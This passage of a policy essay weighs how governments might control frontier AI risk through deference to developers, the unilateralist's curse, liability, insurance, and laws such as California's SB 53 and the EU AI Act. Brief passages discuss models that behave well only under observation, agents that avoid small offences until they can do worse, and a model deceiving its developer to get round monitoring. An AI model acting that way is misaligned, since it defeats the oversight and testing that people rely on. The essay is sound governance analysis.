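The argument for deferring to developers is that judging how dangerous a model is takes detailed knowledge of it, that developers know their own models best, and that people who know more usually judge better. For the same reasons, most of us trust engineers to say whether a bridge will hold.

The advantage of working inside an AI company is probably growing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, where outsiders can't study them. One interviewee said people inside the laboratories had seen each argument for an imminent slowdown proved false. Those people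 have evidence outsiders lack, and they were right about this when many academics were wrong.

However, engineers earned their authority on bridges by building many of them and finding out why some fell down. Nobody has that kind of record with superintelligence. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance of every occupation being automatable until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects.

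Building AI and understanding how it might go wrong are also different skills. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least worried, but the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so it isn't obvious which group a government should follow.

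### Who chooses to build AI

People who think a technology is too dangerous are less likely to take a job building it, so its builders may think it safer than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere do.

Suppose 300 researchers know the same facts. A hundred of them put the chance of disaster at 1%, another hundred at 10% and the rest at 30%. Everyone in the first group is willing to work for a frontier developer, but only half of the second group and a tenth of the third are. The average estimate is 13.7% among all 300 researchers and 5.6% among the 160 willing to work for a developer. This difference can arise even if all the researchers are honest and well informed.

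The real companies don't fit this example neatly, since people worried about AI founded several of them. Astral Codex Ten points out that Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind, and that a group of OpenAI safety researchers left to start Anthropic. These companies seem to attract people who expect AI to be very powerful, whether they fear it or not. Several interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the frontier labs.

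Selection probably has a stronger effect on another belief among employees, that the world is better off if their own company builds advanced AI than if somebody else does. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo says that senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and think that stopping would make things worse. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Anyone who loses that belief has a good reason to resign, as Coxon did, so near-unanimity among those who remain is poor evidence that it is true. An outsider has more reason to defer to a developer about what its model can do than about whether the developer should exist.

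### Money and judgement

Financial interest can affect the judgement of honest people. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may look harder for flaws in a worrying test result than in a reassuring one. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

The direction of the bias is harder to guess. A company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to play down the danger, but talk of catastrophe can help it attract investment by making its models sound enormously powerful. Sceptics told Field and colleagues that frontier laboratories have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers. Hubinger's warning doesn't fit the investment motive well, since he also said his employer wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

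Money may affect what people do about a danger more than how large they think it is. A researcher can sincerely put the risk of extinction at 10% and still find it much easier to stay in a well-paid job than to ask whether a 10% risk is acceptable. Irving thinks most people at the laboratories have good intentions, but that market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. He also thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and says any of them could stop on its own. If he is right, the companies' belief that they are locked in a race may be a convenient one.

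### The most optimistic company decides

Even if selection and money had no effect and every company cared only about the common good, deferring to companies one at a time would lead to too many dangerous releases. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

In their model, N actors can each take some step that affects everybody. Each estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. If the step is in fact harmful, each actor has some probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The probability that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

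1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five firms could each release a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one releases and the public gets a bad outcome, even though each firm is right 80% of the time. With ten firms, that chance rises to 89%.

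The average of the five estimates might be very accurate, but the firm with the highest opinion of the release decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

Frontier developers run similar tests and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The next table keeps each firm's chance of error at 20% but varies how much of it comes from a mistake all five make together. It also shows what would happen if a release needed approval from three of the five.

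| Who decides on a harmful release | Independent mistakes | Half of each firm's 20% is a shared mistake | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one firm may release | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Three of the five must approve | 6% | 11% | 20% |

A vote among the firms greatly reduces errors if their mistakes are independent, but doesn't reduce them at all if the firms all make the same ones. Letting any one firm veto a release would stop more of the harmful releases than a vote would, but it would also block more safe ones. If each of five firms independently had a 20% chance of mistaking a safe release for a dangerous one, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would block it.

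Besides voting, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors can share their evidence and discount their own optimism. A firm that wants to release when four equally competent firms don't should suspect that it is the one making the mistake. In one version of the model, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of the value of doing so is at least one standard deviation of its typical error above zero. Actors can also keep their opinions but accept a group decision or a law, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they had agreed on safety guidelines the following year. A national law leaves the same problem between countries, because the most optimistic country can still go ahead.

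*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that not every agent who can act alone is subject to the unilateralist's curse, because a rational one takes it into account. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, but they doubt that people can reason this way in practice. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a release seems particularly unlikely to decide against it for this reason.

Another objection is that acting without permission has often been good for the world. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their advice. A vote among everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, for example, would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent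 so strongly that a bias toward acting alone did some good. That may be right for ideas and leaks, but it is less reassuring for a technology that might cause an irreversible disaster, because one bad enough failure could outweigh all the successes.

### Critics are selected too

People outside the companies may also misjudge the risk. Someone who finds AI frightening is more likely to study AI safety, attend a talk about extinction or agree to an interview about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording of the question and the passage of time may explain part of the gap, but the study also points to the audience's self-selection.

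Academics may dismiss runaway AI progress partly to protect their reputations. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise an idea risk looking as if they don't know enough. Similarly, employees of AI laboratories may take runaway progress seriously partly because their bosses do.

Sceptics also have reasons unrelated to their reputations or anybody's profits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a normal technology. They think even a very capable system changes the world only as fast as companies and institutions adopt it, which leaves time to find and correct failures. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some systems can already test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes,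 but denies that this alone demonstrates "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned more specific limits. Eleven raised the supply of computing power, and fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which many of those fifteen expected to be harder to automate.

These arguments could be wrong. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is some evidence that such limits haven't yet taken effect, although it doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. Where Narayanan and Klainerman work has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound. Selection and money are reasons not to judge a claim by how many experts hold it or take an estimate on trust, but anyone can check these arguments directly.

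Outsiders can also check predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, practised forecasters and the public for specific predictions and measures their accuracy, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Accurate predictions about next year's AI progress would be a better reason to defer to someone than a job title, though they wouldn't prove that person right about extinction.

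### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't settle whether to release a model. Two researchers might agree that a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing mass deaths and a good chance of speeding up medical research, yet one might think it worthwhile and the other monstrous. No further test of the model would resolve their disagreement. Experts deserve some deference on the estimate, but they should have no more say than any other citizen in how much danger other people must live with.

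This distinction applies to worried experts too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That preference combines an estimate of the danger with a view about what the benefits are worth, and only the estimate draws on their expertise.

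Keeping the two apart also makes some technical disagreements less important. If a legislature decided to tolerate at most a 1% chance of human extinction, every figure in Irving's range of 10% to 90% would be too high, so it wouldn't need to narrow that range. It would still need to know whether Irving or LeCun was closer to the truth.

An estimate of the risk always depends on some value judgments, such as whether permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe if everyone survives. It also depends on what people do next, which is the useful part of Amodei's objection to giving a single number. Developers could instead estimate the danger under several policies and let others choose between them. But developers would then have an incentive to make their preferred policy look safer, so someone else would have to check the estimates.

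It is harder to say who may make the choice. People can usually accept a risk for themselves, and a customer who uses a chatbot arguably does so, but a bystander on another continent has not agreed to any risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governments and other rule-making bodies.

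Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem of who should vote on a risky step. Limiting the vote to those able to take the step is simple, but it excludes anyone who judged the step harmful years ago and so never gained the ability to take it. For AI, that would exclude every company and university that stayed out of the race because of the danger. It also excludes everyone else who would suffer the consequences. If two of three developers favour a release and nearly all of the millions affected oppose it, the developers' majority doesn't seem to give them the right to proceed. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone affected, or everyone competent to judge, but leave the question open.

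Nobody can hold a vote of everyone affected by a frontier model, and opinion polls are a poor substitute. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Neither this survey nor the poll on regulation that Thomas cites shows what chance of disaster people would accept.

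An elected legislature has the best claim of any existing body to set AI safety policy. It represents many of the people at risk, it can weigh AI against other things they care about, and they can vote it out. But it doesn't represent people in other countries, who would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so even a democratic decision in Washington would impose a risk on billions of people who had no say. A company has a weaker claim because its executives answer to shareholders, and customers who refuse its product are still exposed to the danger.

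A few executives now make much of this choice by default. Hatheway sees Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as an example, since the public depended on the judgement of whoever happened to be in charge. Legislators may not realise they have left the choice to others. If Anyone Builds It reports that policymakers in Washington often assume the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem.

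## Liability and insurance for harm

Legislators can let AI developers decide which precautions to take and still make bad decisions more expensive for them. Under a liability rule, a developer pays for the damage if its AI hurts someone, including a bystander.

### What a court needs to know

Governments need little technical knowledge in advance to rely on liability, because officials don't have to pick tests or capability thresholds. A judge looks at one accident after it has happened, when the damage is visible and both sides can bring experts. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued in its *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) on a draft of the California report that liability also scales automatically with risk. If a new model is twice as dangerous as the last one, its developer can expect to pay twice the damages without anyone rewriting a rule.

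How much the court has to know depends on the legal standard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that current American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. Under this negligence standard, premise 1 applies to courts too. Alignment has few well-established precautions, and a judge would struggle to decide whether a test that nobody ran would have caught the fault.

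Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. A court then has to determine only what caused the harm and how much damage it did. Developers and their customers could still divide liability between themselves by contract. Bystanders have no such contract, so the Institute for Law & AI would not let companies waive liability to them.

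Liability also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, since it may run any risk it is willing to pay for. This is sensible when the harm is lost files, but harder to defend when people could die.

### Shavell's four factors

Economists compared liability with safety regulation long before anyone proposed either for AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

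Frontier developers know more than officials, which is a reason to favour liability. But a company acts on the risk it perceives. If it thinks a disaster is a tenth as likely as it is, it will expect a tenth of the damages and spend too little on prevention, even if it could pay the damages in full. Liability therefore changes the behaviour of a company that ignores harm to bystanders much more than that of a company that sincerely thinks the danger is small.

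Regulation has an advantage over liability, at least for the largest disasters, because firms may be unable to pay for all the harm they do. Lawyers call such firms *judgment-proof*. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth taking. But a firm that can lose at most $1 trillion would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 billion a year, so it declines. It would need to have $4 trillion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

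The chance of a lawsuit varies with the type of harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar installation company, sued Google for $110 million over erroneous search results, which it blamed for $24 million in lost sales, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Courts can handle such a case because it has one defendant, an identifiable error and a loss in dollars. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also had a known victim and a known source. But if criminals use a model to write an attack, the victims have to find out which model it was and then persuade a court that its developer shares the blame. If a company expects victims to sue successfully only one time in four, it will count only a quarter of the harm.

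Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit safe and dangerous companies alike. This matters less for frontier AI because there are few companies to inspect. The $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks the US testing centre needs is only 0.2% of the $50 billion in the example.

Knowledge and, more weakly, administrative cost favour liability. The limits on what defendants can pay and the difficulty of suing them favour regulation, particularly for the worst disasters. Shavell's analysis supports the familiar division in which courts handle ordinary accidents, while direct regulation covers major hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI produces both kinds of harm, sometimes from the same model.

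Society can also use liability and regulation together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither is always better and that using both is generally an advantage. For example, a regulator that can't tell which developers are most dangerous might require all of them to spend $1 billion on testing. Under regulation alone, a developer that knows its model is unusually risky would have no reason to spend more. Liability would give it a reason, and the required minimum would still apply to a developer that expects to go bankrupt or never be sued.

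### How compulsory insurance would work

Insurance is supposed to cover damages that a firm can't pay. Such a firm won't buy it voluntarily, because it would be paying premiums for damages it would otherwise escape, so the law has to require it.

1. A legislature makes developers liable for certain harms and requires them to carry insurance up to a set amount.
2. An insurer examines a developer, estimates the claims it is likely to cause, and charges a premium based on that estimate.
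3. The developer pays every year, so it feels part of the cost of a disaster long before one happens.
4. The developer can reduce its premium by taking precautions that the insurer is able to check. The insurer may also refuse cover without them.
5. After a disaster, the insurer pays the victims up to the limit of the policy.

An insurer might demand precautions because, once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every claim it prevents. It may also value a precaution more than its customer does. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, and the insurer has more reason than the homeowner to consider that benefit because it insures many of those houses too. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would gain from safety research that helped them all.

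Some evidence suggests that insurers can change behaviour. American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. A study cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became another 30% safer.

But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a customer with less to lose has less reason to be careful. It improves safety only if the insurer's demands do more good than this does harm. Insurers often find it cheaper to defeat a claim than to prevent an accident. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who kept damaging findings about a breach from being disclosed. Under a negligence standard, an insurer with a monopoly might even prefer the industry's safety standards to stay low, because a company that meets the usual standard is harder to sue.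 Strict liability gives insurers fewer grounds to contest a claim, since the claimant doesn't have to prove negligence.

Insurers also can't reward precautions they can't verify. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers don't know which models their customers run, how they govern those models, or whether their claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims. Insurers that can't judge a risk tend to avoid it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Policy Press.

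### Whether insurers could restrain a frontier developer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* looks at this question in two steps. The first is to find where companies take too little care, because an insurer can't improve on incentives that already work. The second is to ask whether insurers would demand more care in practice. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company didn't fund the research.

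Insurers seem to have little to add where accidents are small and frequent and the victims are customers, because developers already lose business over such accidents. Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare catastrophes that would mostly hurt bystanders.

Trout had expected to find that companies were careless mainly because they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, as he had argued in earlier work, but he came to doubt it. Even a very large company can buy only about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could already pay that much. Start-ups looked less able to pay when he gathered his figures in mid-2025, but Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. He also guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to keep $20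 billion in cash for accidents.

He gives more weight to other causes, including the race for market share. Developers underinvest in safety research because their rivals can copy the results. One company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power, but the careless company would bear only part of that loss. Founders of start-ups also tend to be overconfident.

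Insurance could help with overconfidence in particular. Under liability alone, a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe relies on its own estimate of the risk, but with insurance it has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate.

But insurance cover is small compared with the possible harm. In the $10 trillion example, if the developer had $20 billion of cover, the precaution would reduce its insurer's expected claims by only $100 million a year. No discount based on that saving would persuade the developer to spend $20 billion. The insurer would have to refuse cover unless the developer took the precaution, and it might not do so, because its own loss is also capped at $20 billion. Trout argues that measures against large but survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of the worst ones, to the extent that the two have the same causes.

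The effect of requiring insurance depends largely on how the legislature writes the requirement. If it covers many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million, Trout expects insurers to sell cheap policies and learn from the claims. He expects the largest developers to use *captives*, insurance companies they own, and so continue to assess their own risks. He would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that policies normally exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He would also ban captives and require insurers to be financially strong.

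Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover up to several hundred million dollars of this risk, for yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is small next to the more than $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. But Trout thinks insurers probably wouldn't offer coverage much above $500 million.

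Trout would prefer developers to buy their coverage from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want to know how careful they were. The mutual could also borrow the developers' engineers, who understand the risk better than anyone at an ordinary insurer. If the developers refused to set one up, the government could force existing insurers to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

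Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make each frontier firm partly liable for catastrophes caused by the others, which would give them all a reason to monitor one another and share alignment techniques. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. In 1975 Congress made American operators share responsibility for very large accidents, but according to Trout they began to police each other effectively only after the accident at Three Mile Island. That plant already had liability insurance when the accident happened, from an insurer that now employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants.

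The AI Frontiers essay on referees, which the Institute for Law & AI republished in 2026, argues more directly for compulsory insurance. It proposes insurance as an alternative to licensed auditors, who would depend on developers for their fees. Developers pay insurers too, but an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money when claims arrive. This is an advantage if claims arrive soon enough. When the risk is a rare disaster, an underwriter could charge far too little for a decade and retire before a claim revealed the mistake.

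### Disasters that insurers can't price or pay for

Insurers normally base premiums on past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe. Trout finds that, despite having little data, insurers priced nuclear accidents and the effect of pandemics on life insurance fairly well because they knew such events could happen. They were unprepared for the attacks of September 2001 and the business closures during COVID-19, and suffered ruinous losses. AI may produce more surprises of that kind.

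Trout reports an objection by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers will find it especially hard to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. If so, they would base premiums on easily measured things, such as a company's size and the industries it sells to. Such premiums would give a company a reason to scale back its activities but not to make them safer. Trout replies that scaling back would still help if competition makes developers release too much too soon, and that a government agency would also struggle to judge the risk.

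Another problem is that the claims may all come at once. An insurer covering 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, can expect about 100 fires a year, and the total will rarely be below 80 or above 120. But suppose it covers five developers that all use the same flawed technique, with a 1% chance a year that the flaw causes a disaster at all five. It would pay nothing in most years, but a disaster would bring five enormous claims in the same week. Insuring more developers with the same flaw would only increase the number of claims that week.

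Catastrophe bonds could spread such a loss more widely. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happened. Until then, the developer would pay them something like a premium. The money would already be there when victims needed it. However, investors would have to estimate the same unknown risk, and they would probably put up billions rather than trillions.

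Proof of causation is a problem for insurance as well as for lawsuits, because liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable. Liability insurance also works badly when harm appears long after the act that caused it. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, after some of the companies responsible had ceased to exist. Frontier models change every few months, so a court examining an AI injury ten years later might have trouble reconstructing what the developer knew.

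For disasters too big for private insurers, Trout (2024) proposed that the government provide the insurance and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue or be compensated, so for that risk the fee would act as a tax on dangerous activity, and it could pay for safety research. He recommended basing the fee on effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. That is easy to administer, but two developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee even if one was far more careful. To charge the careful one less, somebody would have to judge its precautions, which requires the knowledge that liability was supposed to let the government do without.

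### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes a way to make developers pay for risking a disaster that no court could deal with afterwards. A developer that caused a smaller accident that might have been a catastrophe would owe punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the uninsurable risk it took.

Suppose a fault in a developer's agents has a 10% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion a year. If courts add $10 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer pays an extra $1 billion a year on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. In general, the extra award is the expected harm from the disaster divided by the chance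 of the smaller accident.

The award has to be larger when the near miss is rarer. If the near miss had only a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer might be unable to pay. If disaster struck without a near miss first, the developer would never pay the award.

American courts couldn't do this now. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, says the law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He wants strict liability and more flexible awards. By February 2026 he was also calling for insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). He says most of his critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would adopt the plan.

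Even if neither doubt is justified, companies might prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could train its agents to avoid the small offences that lead to lawsuits, and end up with agents that behave well until they have a chance to do something much worse. The public would then face most of the same danger without the warnings. Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes that courts award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

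That is a reasonable principle, but a court would find it very hard to apply. It would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen and how much a particular precaution would have lowered that chance. A jury would award nothing extra if it believed LeCun, but might bankrupt the company if it believed Irving. Ordinary strict liability avoids these questions because it covers only harm that has occurred.

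Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should mainly fill gaps until governments have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers put other people at risk without paying for it. He is right that liability gives developers an incentive to prevent accidents that a court can trace to them and that they can pay for. For a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue it, his proposal depends on courts being able to estimate the risk, mostly from evidence that the developer holds.

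## Rules that make companies supply the knowledge

Developers hold most of the evidence a court would need, and a legislature can order them to hand over some of it before anyone is hurt. Lawmakers don't need to understand a frontier model in detail to do this, but they have to choose what kind of order to give.

### Prescribing the method, the result or the planning

A technology-based rule prescribes a method. For example, a legislature could require developers to train AI agents only on computers with no internet connection. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, but lawmakers would have to know that the method works and will still work a year later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, so a method that looks sensible when a bill passes may soon be obsolete.

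A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the method to the company. For example, a law might allow a model to give useful answers to at most one in 1,000 questions from an official test on biological weapons. Such a rule works if the test measures what lawmakers care about.

No test shows whether a model is aligned. Suppose a law allowed a model to seriously defy its instructions at most once in a million tasks. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks would be (1 − 0.000001)^n, which falls to 5% at about three million tasks. A developer would therefore need about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the standard. It might be able to run that many, but the result would apply only to tasks like the ones tested, and a model that behaved well only under observation could still pass.

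A management-based rule requires a developer to work out how its models could cause a disaster, choose tests and safeguards, put them in a written plan and follow it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied rules of this kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They found that such rules can work well where officials have trouble measuring results and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. A fish cannery and a dairy, for instance, have to look for contamination in different places, and each knows its own production line better than an inspector does.

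Frontier AI seems to fit both conditions. But food inspectors can occasionally test fish for bacteria, and nobody has an equivalent test for alignment. Requiring a company to plan also doesn't change its incentives. In a 2001 working paper, Coglianese and Lazer wrote that management-based regulation moves discretion from the regulator to the company, which is risky if the company has reason to choose less safety than the public would. In a later paper, they warn that "good management" is ambiguous and that regulators have to step in at several stages. Lawmakers can therefore write a management-based rule with little technical knowledge, but someone still needs that knowledge to judge the plans.

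### California's SB 53

California adopted this design in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law written specifically for frontier AI safety and transparency. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller developers that cross the computing threshold have fewer duties.

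The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

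When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are confidential, but they could be the most useful part of the law because a company may use its most capable models for months before selling them.

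Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, counting a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law might not require a report if an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody or deceiving its developer.

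The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives some legal force to promises a company makes outside its framework. But the Office of Emergency Services can't reject a weak framework or block a model's release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

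SB 53 is a reduced version of the vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the older bill would have required safety measures before training began, a way to shut a model down completely, and yearly outside audits. Fines for repeat violations could have reached 30% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Dropping these provisions made the law less dependent on officials' technical judgement, because checking that a company has published a document is much easier than checking that its shutdown system works.

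### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That ban would have prescribed a result and left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, brought most of the act close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law keeps a short deadline for reporting incidents and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

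The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these requirements. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send the authorities a report on each model that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

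| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Any provider of a systemic-risk model, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

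The European Commission gained the power to enforce the act against these providers on 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

It is less clear whether the office has enough experts to use these powers well. The Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also has to oversee other parts of the AI Act.

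As of December 2026, these laws are too new to offer much evidence about enforcement. New York's hasn't taken effect, and the AI Office has had its powers for four months. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymised, isn't due until January 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported there. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its guardrails, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but that lawsuit doesn't rely on any of these three laws.

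The United Kingdom has a well-funded testing body but no equivalent law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator that would apply general principles to the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator could adapt more easily than a detailed statute, but its officials would have to decide what each principle means for a particular model, which takes more expertise than collecting frameworks.

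A company can write a single document for several of these laws. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers SB 53 and the European code. It applies "relevant parts" of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. A single document avoids duplication and makes comparison easier, but a company may commit to less in a document written for regulators than in its own policy.

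### Regulating the company

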